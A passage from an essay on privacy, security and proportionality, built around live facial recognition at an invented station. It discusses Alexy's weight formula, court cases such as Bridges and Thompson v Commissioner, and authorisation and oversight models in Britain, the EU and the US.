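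| Plausible (1/2) | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 2 × 1/2 = 4 | Tie |
| Reliable (1) | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | Security prevails |

Better evidence reverses the result here even though nobody's values have changed, so even a city very concerned about violence has a reason to pay for a proper trial before buying the cameras. If the competing values weigh equally, Alexy lets the legislature decide whether to adopt the measure.

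One of Alexy's own examples is a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. In 1992 the Federal Constitutional Court found that the first insult couldn't justify the payment but the second could. On Alexy's reading, the payment was a serious interference with free speech. The first insult, one of a series of joke titles for various people, did the officer moderate harm at most. The second seriously humiliated him, so the harm to him and the interference with free speech were tied, and the payment for that insult could stand.

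### Do the numbers mean anything?

Critics say that the formula is falsely precise. If privacy and security are incommensurable, nobody has measured the 2 or the 4, and multiplying them gives a made-up answer. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared this kind of balancing to "judging whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". The legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis similarly objected in 2009 that balancing treats a moral question about what a person is entitled to as a question about quantities.

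The choice of scale can decide a case even when the facts about the cameras and the judgement of what is serious stay the same. If "serious" scores 3 instead of 4, then with the plausible evidence in the table, security scores 3 × 2 × 1/2 = 3 against 4 for privacy, so privacy prevails instead of tying with security.

Alexy replies that the numbers only stand for judgements such as "light" and "serious", which people still have to defend in words. He chose a scale that doubles because he thinks a right becomes increasingly hard to override as the interference with it deepens. Another defender, the Brazilian legal scholar Virgílio Afonso da Silva, argues that people can compare values without a common unit. For example, they can see that a trivial loss of privacy matters less than a grave danger to life.

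This reply works for lopsided cases but is much weaker for close ones, where a board most wants help. A board can still use the formula to find which judgement a decision depends on. It could run the formula with several scales and rely only on results that are the same on every scale. In the example, privacy prevails at 1/4 and security at 1 whether "serious" scores 3 or 4, so the members need to argue only about the middle case.

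The formula also has no variable for the number of people affected, so the board must decide whether to count scanning 50,000 faces as one light interference, as 50,000 light ones, or as something worse than either.

### Where surveillance measures have failed

*S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008) concerned two people whose fingerprints and DNA the police had kept. S. was arrested at 11 for attempted robbery and later acquitted. Michael Marper's partner had accused him of harassment, but the couple reconciled and prosecutors dropped the case. The government told the European Court of Human Rights that DNA profiles it would once have deleted had since matched traces from thousands of crimes. The judges accepted that keeping the profiles had helped, but noted that the figures didn't show how many matches had led to convictions, or that the police had needed to keep everyone's data indefinitely.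 Scotland kept unconvicted adults' DNA only if they were suspected of violent or sexual crimes, and only for a limited time. The court unanimously found the English rules "blanket and indiscriminate" and held that they failed to strike a fair balance.

The EU's Court of Justice stopped one stage earlier in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). An EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help, even though some people would find ways to avoid leaving any. It struck the directive down because it went beyond what was strictly necessary. The directive covered everybody, including people with no link to crime, and didn't require a court or other independent body to approve access. The court never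 had to decide how much privacy a solved murder is worth. (In 2020 it allowed governments to order such general retention temporarily when they face a serious threat to national security.)

In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the main problem was that the aim was so minor. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. The police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him by facial recognition and apparently used live cameras to find him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280, for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. The European Court of Human Rights strongly doubted that Russian law set adequate limits on the technology, but based its decision on the lack of any pressing need. The Court said that live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification. The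 Russian police had no duty to record their use of the technology, so the judges had to infer it from how quickly officers found him.

In *Bridges* (2020), the leading British case, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police lacked a sufficient legal basis for scanning faces in public. The force had scanned Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. The court found that the rules didn't make clear whom the police could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. One watchlist category covered "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The court also held that the force hadn't done enough to check its software for racial or sexual bias.

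Bridges lost on proportionality, however. The judges considered the effect on him negligible, since nobody had stopped him and the system had deleted his data almost at once. As Holgate and Farbey recall, the court added that the number of other people affected did not give this effect more weight, because weighing it was a matter of judgement, not multiplication. The court was thus comparing one person's loss of privacy with everyone's gain in safety, which is the comparison Regan objected to. The Metropolitan Police's own policy is more demanding, since it treats a deployment as harder to justify the more people it affects.

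### Thompson and Carlo

Shaun Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols the streets to keep young people away from violence. On 23 February 2024 he walked past police cameras near London Bridge, and the software matched him to his brother. The police wanted the brother for breaching bail after he was accused of seriously injuring Thompson, so the alert directed officers to the alleged victim.

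The officers doubted they had the right man, but they questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after checking the national police database for information about his brother, and a passport photograph on his phone confirmed who he was. According to Big Brother Watch, the stop lasted over 20 minutes and the officers also inspected him for scars and tattoos.

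Thompson took the police to court in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. Carlo had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation because the police had announced they would use the cameras there. The police then reviewed their policy, replaced it in September 2024 and paid Thompson a settlement. He and Carlo withdrew their claims about the old policy and challenged the new one, so the High Court never ruled on whether the stop had been lawful.

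The new policy allows live facial recognition for only three kinds of use:

- At hotspots. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police district. Officers may also scan places where missing people are likely to be.
- In protective security operations. These cover critical national infrastructure, such as Heathrow Airport in November 2025, and public events where intelligence points to a likely threat.
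- On specific intelligence that someone eligible for the watchlist is likely to be at a particular place.

The claimants argued that the definition of a crime hotspot left officers free to choose almost any busy place. Their expert, a professor of operational research, estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85 per cent of the force's area, or 62 per cent if he counted only roads and paths. The police estimated that hotspots covered 25 per cent of London, and that the parts of hotspots where a camera could stand covered 7.6 per cent.

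On 21 April 2026 Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim. They refused to admit the expert's reports and held that his figures wouldn't have mattered, because a rule can cover most of a city without letting officers act on a whim. The policy had to limit why, where and whom the police scan, and the judges found that it did. At a hotspot, for instance, many of the people on the watchlist must be linked to the kinds of crime committed there. The policy also allows the police to rely on "operational experience", which the judges took to mean the knowledge of the whole force, not one officer's hunch. A senior officer must also assess every deployment for proportionality and refuse any that is disproportionate.

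The judges were right that coverage and arbitrariness are different. But coverage would matter a good deal at the balancing stage. Because the police compare each area with others in its own district, even the quietest district in London will always have hotspots.

Longer watchlists produce more false alerts, and Holgate and Farbey themselves describe a laboratory test that confirms this. That casts doubt on their claim about people who may go on a hotspot's list without any connection to the place, such as those wanted by a court. They say that adding these names causes no more intrusion on innocent people, provided that the list can locate someone. In the 130 deployments that the Equality and Human Rights Commission's statistician examined, the average London watchlist held 15,537 names, and the cameras correctly identified about nine of those people per deployment. Most of the other names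 raised the risk of a false alert without helping to locate anyone.

The claimants' barrister told the judges that they were not challenging proportionality, and the High Court's summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), repeats this. The judges therefore decided that the policy makes officers consider proportionality, but they did not decide whether London's scanning is proportionate. Perhaps the claimants avoided the question because *Bridges* had called the effect on a passer-by negligible. *Glukhin*, which requires the highest level of justification, might have helped them, but it doesn't appear in the judgment.

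William Page, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, lists other open questions in a post for the law blog Inforrm. The judges didn't consider whether the scanning was necessary, and the claimants barely developed their argument about racial discrimination. The police may have used the same watchlist in different places, but the judges treated this as a question about how officers apply the policy. They also declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon. SC Media reports that the police plan to use similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, so the courts may soon face this question again.

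Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for it. By early December 2026 there was no public report of permission to appeal or of a hearing, so the ruling stands. The government's planned statute could change the rules before any appeal court hears the case. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner has asked how that statute will measure necessity and proportionality, and the government has not yet explained this.

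### The station, stage by stage

Suppose the invented station is in a country whose courts follow the European Convention. The proposed watchlist criteria, a violent offence or a court ban, are clear enough to meet the legal basis requirement, as long as the police publish them along with the location and hours of scanning. If the police chief added "other persons of interest", the scheme would have the same defect as the South Wales scheme.

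The board defines the aim as reducing robberies and sexual assaults at the station. Reassurance and the landlord's wish to count customers therefore can't justify the cameras, and the board can compare the cameras with guards and lighting as ways to achieve the aim.

To judge suitability, the board asks the police to review the last 48 robberies. Suppose the police identified the robber in 20 of them, and five of those robbers had already met the criteria for the watchlist. If the unsolved cases are similar, the cameras could have recognised the robber beforehand in 12 of the 48. The software might miss half of these people in real conditions, so the scheme would prevent about six robberies, plus any that the cameras deter. It passes because it would prevent some robberies. The police should do the same count for the sexual assaults. If none of the attackers could have been on the list, the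 chief has no evidence that recognising faces would prevent such assaults, and he should stop citing them.

The necessity test can narrow the scheme from all-day to evening scanning. Suppose five of the six prevented robberies would have happened after nine in the evening. Scanning only from nine until midnight would prevent one fewer robbery in six months and spare the 48,000 regular daytime passengers, including the commuter. On the strict version of necessity, the evening scheme doesn't rule out all-day scanning, because it prevents slightly less crime. On the *Bank Mellat* version, the board can reasonably say that one more robbery doesn't compromise the aim unacceptably, and so reject all-day scanning. The board must also have good evidence that guards and better lighting wouldn't work as well as the evening scheme. Suppose the city has tried both for six months and the robberies have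 continued.

The board still has to weigh evening scanning against the remaining robberies. It rates the threat to security as serious and the evidence for the cameras as plausible, so security scores 4 × 2 × 1/2 = 4. For an ordinary evening passenger, whose face the system measures and deletes, the interference is light, so privacy scores 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. Security prevails, though a member who rated five robberies as only a moderate threat would score the two values equally.

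Now suppose the lookalike works late and sets off five alerts a month. The interference with his privacy is serious, so it scores 4 × 2 × 1 = 8, twice the score for security. Both conclusions hold if "serious" scores 3 instead of 4. The board therefore can't approve even the evening scheme until the police find a way to stop him far less often. Taking the man he resembles off the list would reduce safety somewhat, and how much depends on what that man is wanted for.

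## Choosing who may authorise surveillance and what to forbid

The invented police board can use the proportionality test to decide what to ask, but the answers depend on who gives them. In *Who Holds the Balance?* (2009), the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that people who debate how to balance liberty and security have neglected who does the balancing. He thinks the structure of democratic government tends to favour security over liberty.

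This could happen at the station. If the board refuses the cameras and a man is robbed at knifepoint the next week, journalists will ask the members why. If it approves them, the commuter may quietly start driving to work without any journalist asking about her. The board also gets most of its facts from the police. An arrangement for authorising surveillance should therefore help correct the tilt towards approval. Four existing arrangements address it in different ways, or hardly at all.

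| Arrangement | Who gives permission | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Police policy, as in Britain now | A senior officer | The force's own rules, within the general law |
| Ban with exceptions, as in the European Union | A judge or other independent authority | Strict necessity for a purpose listed in the law |
| Local vote, as in some American cities | Elected councillors, or sometimes the voters | Whatever persuades a majority |
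| Secret court, as for American foreign intelligence | Judges who approve a whole programme for a year | Whether the government's procedures satisfy the statute and the constitution |

### British police policy and the promised statute

British police forces authorise their own use of live facial recognition, an arrangement that survived the challenge by Thompson and Carlo. In London, a senior officer has to approve each deployment, but this may make little difference. According to Liberty, every Metropolitan Police deployment in 2025 used a watchlist of between 14,919 and 16,883 people, with almost no variation across London. Lists of similar length can contain different names, but if officers were choosing names to suit each place, a few lists would probably be short. Liberty also cites an investigation that found police had put hundreds of children on watchlists, some as young as 12, and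 couldn't give the exact number or the reasons.

On 4 November 2026 the government proposed to replace this patchwork with a statute. The Home Office would give police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations, and merge several watchdogs into one independent oversight body with wider functions. It promises independent testing for bias, a statutory code of practice for the police and a separate code for businesses. The law would require police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so officers could deploy the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area.

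That last condition is weak, because if a watchlist has 16,000 names, officers can reasonably believe that someone on it could be at any large London station on any day. JUSTICE (2026), a British law reform charity, asks for a stricter rule that would require police to have reasonable suspicion tied to the particular deployment, including its location and watchlist.

The new watchdog would mostly act after the event. It would set out standards, scrutinise forces and make recommendations to ministers, and in extreme cases its enforcement action could lead to a court injunction against a force. The announcement mentions no independent body that would approve a deployment beforehand. Ministers would write the police code in consultation with the watchdog, but they have less reason to want strict rules than clear ones, because the same government has just paid £11 million to triple the number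 of camera vans and is advertising their success. The announcement reports that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5 per cent on the previous year during the pilot there, but it doesn't compare Croydon with anywhere else.

The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the proposals on 17 November but listed seven questions they leave open. He asked, for example, which safeguards Parliament will write into the Act and which it will leave to the code. Ministers can usually revise a code more easily than Parliament can amend an Act, so a limit on watchlists would be safer in the Act. He also asked how the rules will be enforced against businesses and whether the watchdog will have enough money.

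The government plans to legislate through a Police Reform Bill. The bill had not reached Parliament when the Commissioner wrote, and there was no public sign of it by early December. On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee opened a general inquiry into police technology, based on the government's earlier white paper (*New inquiry*, 2026). The committee will accept written evidence until 3 February 2027.

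The police haven't waited for Parliament to debate the Bill. On 20 November Big Brother Watch (2026) responded to news that 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trying out handheld face recognition on London's streets. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes official plans to use live scanning for administrative immigration enforcement, which needn't involve a crime. When Parliament does debate the Bill, it will be regulating equipment that officials already own and rely on, so members who want to forbid a use will have to take it away from those officials.

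The proposed law would cover the police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometric systems for law enforcement or some safeguarding work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Liberty had asked for broad coverage because the boundaries between operators are already blurred. One London council planned to spend £3.2 million on surveillance, including live face recognition, and said the scheme could not operate without the police. London's transport authority has considered using face recognition against fare dodgers.

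Private operators are harder to bring under the same rules. In another post for Inforrm, William Page imagines a shopper who passes a police van and then enters a supermarket. Two face recognition systems scan her within minutes under different laws, and her remedy for a mistake depends on which system was at fault. Some retailers have admitted listing "troublemakers" who may have committed no crime. Page would restrict all live face recognition in public places to law enforcement purposes, whoever runs it. The government prefers a separate code for businesses, which may suit shops better but would leave shoppers subject to two sets of rules.

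Critics of the present system disagree about how much of it to keep. Big Brother Watch called for urgent legislation because the technology had spread through police forces and shops without any specific law. Liberty wants independent approval for every live deployment, 14 days' public notice except in urgent cases, and no use at protests. JUSTICE would confine the technology to serious harm and exclude conduct that is criminal only because it breaches a local council's order. Gikay (2026), of Brunel University, would keep internal police approval for most deployments and add independent approval for specified ones. Privacy International, a campaign group, lists both live and handheld recognition among the uses it wants prohibited.

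### The European ban and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act starts from a prohibition. Since February 2025 police have not been allowed to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which includes live facial recognition, unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- To look for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
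- To prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
- To find or identify someone suspected of a crime on a fixed list, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes murder, rape, kidnapping and organised or armed robbery.

A member state must first pass a law permitting such use, and may permit less than the Act allows or nothing at all. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system. Then they need approval for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision binds them. In an urgent case they may start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete what they have gathered.

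The European rule is much narrower than British practice. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. Under the European rule, being on the register would not by itself have justified looking for any of them. At the invented station, a suspected rapist could stay on the watchlist. A man wanted for snatching a phone without a weapon probably could not, unless he belonged to a gang, and neither could someone whose only offence was ignoring a court order banning him from the building.

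Liberty thinks the Act generally strikes the right balance and wants Britain to copy it. Statewatch warns against doing so because it considers the safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The list of crimes supports Liberty's view, since it is clear and stops a force from gradually extending deployments to shoplifters. Statewatch has more reason to worry about the urgency procedure. A deployment at the station from nine until midnight would be over before the 24 hours ran out, so a judge might first hear of it the next morning. Deleting the data then wouldn't help a passenger whom officers had already questioned. A national law could reduce this risk by requiring the police to call a duty judge before they start, as they can for other urgent warrants in many countries.

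The Act's ban has another weakness in the word "real-time". To prevent evasion, it covers matches made after short delays, but police who search recorded footage later face only lighter rules. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let the police ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who committed minor offences, including attending a banned assembly. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act. It was unclear whether the Act's ban applied if the police took still pictures and matched them soon afterwards, though people at the march would hardly notice the difference.

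The Hungarian law also shows how much the European model depends on national governments. The Act sets the outer limit, but each state chooses its authorising body and decides how much of the permitted surveillance to allow. Under the same Act, a judge in one country may ask the police for evidence about every name on the list, while an administrative authority in another may sign a standard form.

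### When cities vote

No federal statute in the United States governs police use of face recognition in general, and much of the rule-making has been local. In May 2019, San Francisco banned its own departments from using the technology. The same ordinance required the city's elected supervisors to approve other surveillance equipment, with a written policy for each kind. Boston banned city use the next year, as did Portland, Oregon, which also forbade private businesses to use face recognition in places open to the public.

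Such votes make officials explain a purchase in public before they spend the money. They can also produce clumsy rules. San Francisco's supervisors had to amend their ban within months because it had made the face unlock on city employees' phones illegal.

Councils can reverse a ban as easily as they pass one. New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020, but relaxed the ban in July 2022, after a rise in violent crime, so that police could use the technology to investigate violent crimes. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters let the police try out new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval. Both changes were legitimate, because voters may change their minds when crime rises. But New Orleans relaxed its ban after only 19 months, which offers little reassurance to people who want a ban that will hold in a crisis.

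A rule can also fail while it's still in force. In 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that New Orleans police had received live face recognition alerts from a private camera network for about two years, although the city's ordinance did not allow them to use the technology in that way. Page describes the same problem in Britain, and it suggests that a local ban should cover information the police receive as well as cameras they own.

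Number-plate cameras have recently tested local control in the other direction. Flock Safety, an American company, supplies cameras that record passing vehicles and lets police in one town search records from others. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract in 2025 after a state audit found that federal border officials had obtained access to Illinois data. Santa Cruz, California, voted to end its contract in January 2026. By November, a campaigner in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) was citing a "widespread outcry" over the cameras as evidence that Americans reject mass surveillance. A few cancelled contracts show that surveillance can shrink and that a council may buy cameras without realising how many outsiders can search the records, but they can't show what Americans in general want.

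Many of the invented station's passengers live outside the city, so a city-wide vote would leave out people whom the cameras scan every day. Night workers from the suburbs who favour the cameras would have no vote, and neither would the commuter who opposes them, if she lives in the next town.

### A court that sits in secret

Some surveillance would be useless if the target knew about it. Congress set up the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for such cases, and the court traditionally approves surveillance one target at a time. But Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person.

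The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains that judges approve the government's surveillance procedures, not individual targets. Once a year, the government submits its procedures for choosing targets, limiting what it gathers about Americans, and searching the collected data. The court checks whether they comply with the statute and the Constitution's protection from unreasonable searches. Agents don't need the court's permission to search for an American's name in messages they already hold.

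The programme has real uses. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that officials credit it with disrupting possible terrorist attacks and helping to kill the al-Qaida leader Ayman al-Zawahri in 2022. Senator Ron Wyden, one of its leading critics, called it "undeniably a useful tool" in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *FISA* (2026).

Surveillance of foreign targets also collects messages from Americans who write to them. FBI analysts have improperly searched the data for information about people connected with the racial justice protests of 2020 and the Capitol riot of January 2021. In April 2024 Congress required agents to record a reason for each search for an American and to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. According to the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, Justice Department overseers learned four months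 later that the FBI had a "filtering" tool whose searches bypassed these rules, and that the Bureau didn't count or track those searches.

The court described this in a March 2025 opinion that also renewed the programme. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) published a redacted version that September, so the public learned of the opinion more than a year after the overseers had found the problem. In March 2026 the court renewed the programme again and objected to tools that analysts used to process the messages. The American Prospect (2026) points out that people knew of this ruling only because the *New York Times* reported it. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Senator Wyden's office, records that the opinion was still classified while the Senate debated the law.

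A secret court also hears mainly from one side, although since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy. An open court can reach a different answer when a defendant takes part. Agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a US permanent resident, at an airport in 2011 as he was on his way to Pakistan, and he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government revealed only after he was in prison that some of its evidence came from earlier surveillance under section 702. In February 2025 a federal judge in New York held that agents should normally have a warrant to search the data for information about an American or a permanent resident. The searches had taken place over many months, and she found it "simply inconceivable" that getting a warrant would have hindered the government.

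The secret court had held in 2024 that no warrant was necessary. The New York ruling is under appeal, and it didn't help Hasbajrami much, because the judge let the evidence stand after finding that agents had followed the approved procedures in good faith. The intelligence agencies also have a serious argument against requiring warrants. They say these searches are often their first step in checking a threat, when they may not yet have the evidence a judge would require. A warrant rule would therefore prevent some useful searches as well as improper ones. Congress could allow for this with a narrow emergency exception that required agents to justify each search to a judge soon afterwards.

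Section 702 expired in June 2026 when Congress failed to extend it. Democrats had withdrawn their support after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist with no known national security experience, as acting intelligence director. Because the refusal had a good deal to do with this appointment, and because the court's March order lets collection continue until 17 March 2027, the lapse is a weaker counterexample to Sagar than it appears. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the newly elected Congress meets, while Wyden is holding out for major reforms. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which members find hard to vote down.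 Congress would then barely have to debate the warrant question.

### Bright lines or case-by-case permission

A ban works best when everybody can see whether officials have broken it. Anyone who sees a scanning van at a protest can tell that a ban on scanning there has been broken, but judging whether a scan was "proportionate" requires access to the police's evidence, and an expert who has it may take months to reach a view that another expert disputes. London moved from vans to fixed cameras to handheld devices before there was any statute, which gives some support to the fear that officials will keep extending whatever they are allowed to start.

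Expansion isn't inevitable, though. Britain had to cut back its DNA database after *S. and Marper*, and American cities have cancelled number-plate cameras. A ban doesn't remove political pressure in a crisis, but it can force politicians who want to lift it to do so in a public, recorded vote. Under a loose policy, a police force can simply send out more surveillance vans.

The usual objection to bans is that they give up valuable uses. If police know that a man who has abducted a child is heading for the station, hardly anyone would want the cameras switched off, and the European Act wouldn't require it. Conditional permission also looks better if the person granting it has good judgement. Of the ten schemes imagined earlier, three would do more good than harm. A judge who approved two of those and one harmful scheme would probably do better than either a ban or automatic approval, unless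 the harmful scheme did more harm than the other two did good. Nobody has measured how well real judges would do, and a judge who hears only from the police may do little better than the officers themselves.

The case for an outright ban is strongest where the body authorising surveillance has a stake in the decision and the public would lose little by forbidding the use. Protests fit that description. Protesters are often criticising the people in power, and identifying them reveals their political opinions as well as their location. Liberty cites a 2019 finding by the London Policing Ethics Panel that 38 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 would stay away from events where they knew police were using live facial recognition. People don't always do what they tell a survey, but even half that number would be a large loss to public life. Under a ban, the police could still arrest anyone they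 saw committing a crime. Supporters of a ban should admit that it would occasionally let a dangerous man hide in a march.

The case for a ban is weaker when the authorities are searching for a named rapist at a station, because they have no obvious political interest in whom they find and the benefit could be large. Justifying a ban would require evidence that permission for such searches tends to spread to other uses or that nobody can supervise them.

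### Who should decide at the station?

Authorisation under police policy alone would be the worst option for the invented station, because the police would be judging their own request. It would be tolerable only if the watchlist were short, the force published its results and the board could stop the scheme at any time. Even then, the board would rely on officers to report the mistakes that might lead it to stop the scheme.

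The European approach fits better if the attackers include known suspects in serious crimes, but it would also shrink the scheme. Suppose evening scanning would prevent five robberies in six months, and only two of them involved a robber who was armed or belonged to a gang. If the police could list only those robbers, the cameras would prevent two robberies in that time, and the board might reasonably spend the money on guards instead. If the police also had evidence that a suspected rapist used the station on weekday evenings, a judge could approve a two-week search for him and then ask what it had found.

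A local vote makes more sense for the earlier decision about whether the city should own such cameras, since that decision commits public money and affects everyone. The board should then let passengers from outside the city give evidence. It should not let voters choose individual names, because they would be poor judges of whether a particular man belongs on a list.

The board has a good reason to refuse the cameras altogether if the landlord is already asking to use them to count customers, the transport company wants to use them to catch fare dodgers, and no regulator can stop either. Approving them would also mean approving uses the board had never weighed. This reason would no longer apply if a statute limited the system to listed crimes and an independent body had the power and staff to enforce that limit.

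The station has little need for a secret court, because signs already tell people about the cameras. Only the evidence against particular people on the watchlist may have to stay confidential. A judge could read it in private, while the police publish the criteria, the operating hours and the number of people on the list. Someone from outside the police should also attend to represent people who aren't on the list. This representative could ask how many passers-by look enough like each listed person to trigger repeated alerts, and what the police plan to do about them.

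## Supervising, correcting and ending surveillance powers

Whoever approves the cameras at the invented station will rely on facts that can change. The robbers may move to a tram stop, the city may put guards back on the platforms, or a software update may alter the error rates. Officers may also start using the cameras to look for fare dodgers, since the equipment is already there.

Emergency powers may outlast the emergencies that justified them. Posner and Vermeule found no evidence in American history that they tend to, but British history offers a possible example. Bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people in November 1974, and within eight days Parliament passed a "temporary" Act that let police hold terrorism suspects for up to a week without charge. Parliament kept renewing or replacing the Act until a permanent law took effect in 2001. The violence in Northern Ireland lasted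 for most of that time, so many of the renewals may have been reasonable. But the permanent law came after the 1998 peace agreement, by which time ministers had begun to cite other kinds of terrorism.

### What a supervisor needs

Supervisors can't learn much if they see only the figures the police choose to publish. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, the British biometrics commissioner, Webster (2026), described the powers the country's planned regulator would need. Police forces could audit themselves, but the regulator would check a sample of their reports and penalise forces that didn't cooperate. Inspectors would visit to confirm, for example, that an appropriate officer had authorised the images on a watchlist and that the force had deleted them on time. A force that broke the rules would get a notice listing the changes it had to make. In serious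 cases the regulator could order it to stop using the technology, and seek a court injunction if necessary.

The power to stop a deployment matters most, because a notice may take weeks to have any effect, while the cameras scan thousands of faces each evening. A regulator who could suspend scanning at once, with the police free to appeal afterwards, would protect passengers better than one who had to go to court first.

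In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, Oswald, McCartney and colleagues also call for compulsory rules. They point to forensic science, where voluntary guidance was not enough to make providers meet the standards. In interviews for PROBabLE Futures, their research project on AI in criminal justice, they found that a rigorous evaluation can take up to 30 per cent of a project's budget, which tempts police forces to rely on the supplier's assurances instead. A national regulator could pay for one proper test, so that 43 forces would not each have to commission their own.

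Oswald and colleagues give another reason not to judge cameras by arrests alone: officers who wait beside one may make fewer targeted arrests of men wanted for violence against women. They also cite research by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, which found that when officers disagreed about a match, they usually accepted the computer's result and tried to stop the person. The lookalike's main protection is the officer who reviews each alert, so an inspector should ask how often officers at the station reject one.

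These powers don't help if the supervisor's post is vacant. In Britain, only the biometrics commissioner can decide certain police applications to keep people's biometric data, and a considerable backlog built up during a long period without a commissioner. Webster wants the new law to let other people carry out the regulator's functions when the post is vacant.

### A watchdog with one member

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows that a supervisor with access to secrets can help end a surveillance program. In 2014 it recommended ending the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, and Congress did so the next year. Congress was also responding to an appeals court ruling that the collection was unlawful and to the approaching expiry of the legal power behind it.

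The oversight board needs at least three members to conduct business, as former member Travis LeBlanc told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers*. It had already fallen below that number by early 2017. Before it did, members hurried to finish several classified reports, including one on the CIA, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

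In January 2025 President Trump dismissed LeBlanc and two other Democrats, leaving Beth Williams as the board's only member. LeBlanc and Edward Felten sued. In May a district judge declared their dismissals void, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Six weeks later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025).

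The two members' case became harder to win in June 2026, when the Supreme Court overturned a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect members of some independent agencies from dismissal at will (CBS News, *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*). The case was still before the appeals court in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to protect the oversight board.

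Williams has continued as the oversight board's only member. In 2026 the board published a report that backed the powers in section 702, and Senator Wyden told people not to "fall for it". In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), a spokesperson replied that staff are allowed to produce reports under rules the board adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum.

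The report's conclusions may be sound, but a single member can't give readers a second assessment of the same secret evidence. Readers had one in 2014, when two of the five members disagreed with part of the majority's view. A legislature that wants a more resilient oversight body could have several institutions appoint its members and let each member stay until a successor arrives.

Outsiders also need to see what supervisors find. The government had 180 days to release the secret court's March 2026 ruling on section 702, according to a lawsuit by EPIC, an American privacy group. That deadline passed on 13 September. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the intelligence director's office agreed in October to handle EPIC's request quickly, then stopped replying. A senator says the court found "major compliance problems". If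 the ruling stays secret, Congress may renew the law before the public learns what those problems were.

### Advice from an ethics committee

An ethics committee can raise objections earlier than an inspector, while the police are still deciding what to build. West Midlands Police, whose area includes Birmingham, has had a data ethics committee since 2019. Its members review proposals for new data tools and advise the chief constable, who makes the decision.

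In 2020 the committee considered a Home Office-funded tool meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers had found a coding error that made its early results look much better than they were. The committee unanimously opposed further work on the tool, and the police never used it in operations.

That was an easy case, because hardly anyone wants a tool that doesn't work. It would be harder for the committee to persuade the police to reject a tool that worked and that they wanted, so one success doesn't show how often the force follows its advice. If the invented city sets up such a committee, the police should answer each recommendation in writing and publish a yearly count of those they accepted, changed and refused. Oswald and colleagues similarly ask decision-makers to tell communities how their views affected the outcome, including when officials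 didn't adopt them.

### Deleting data

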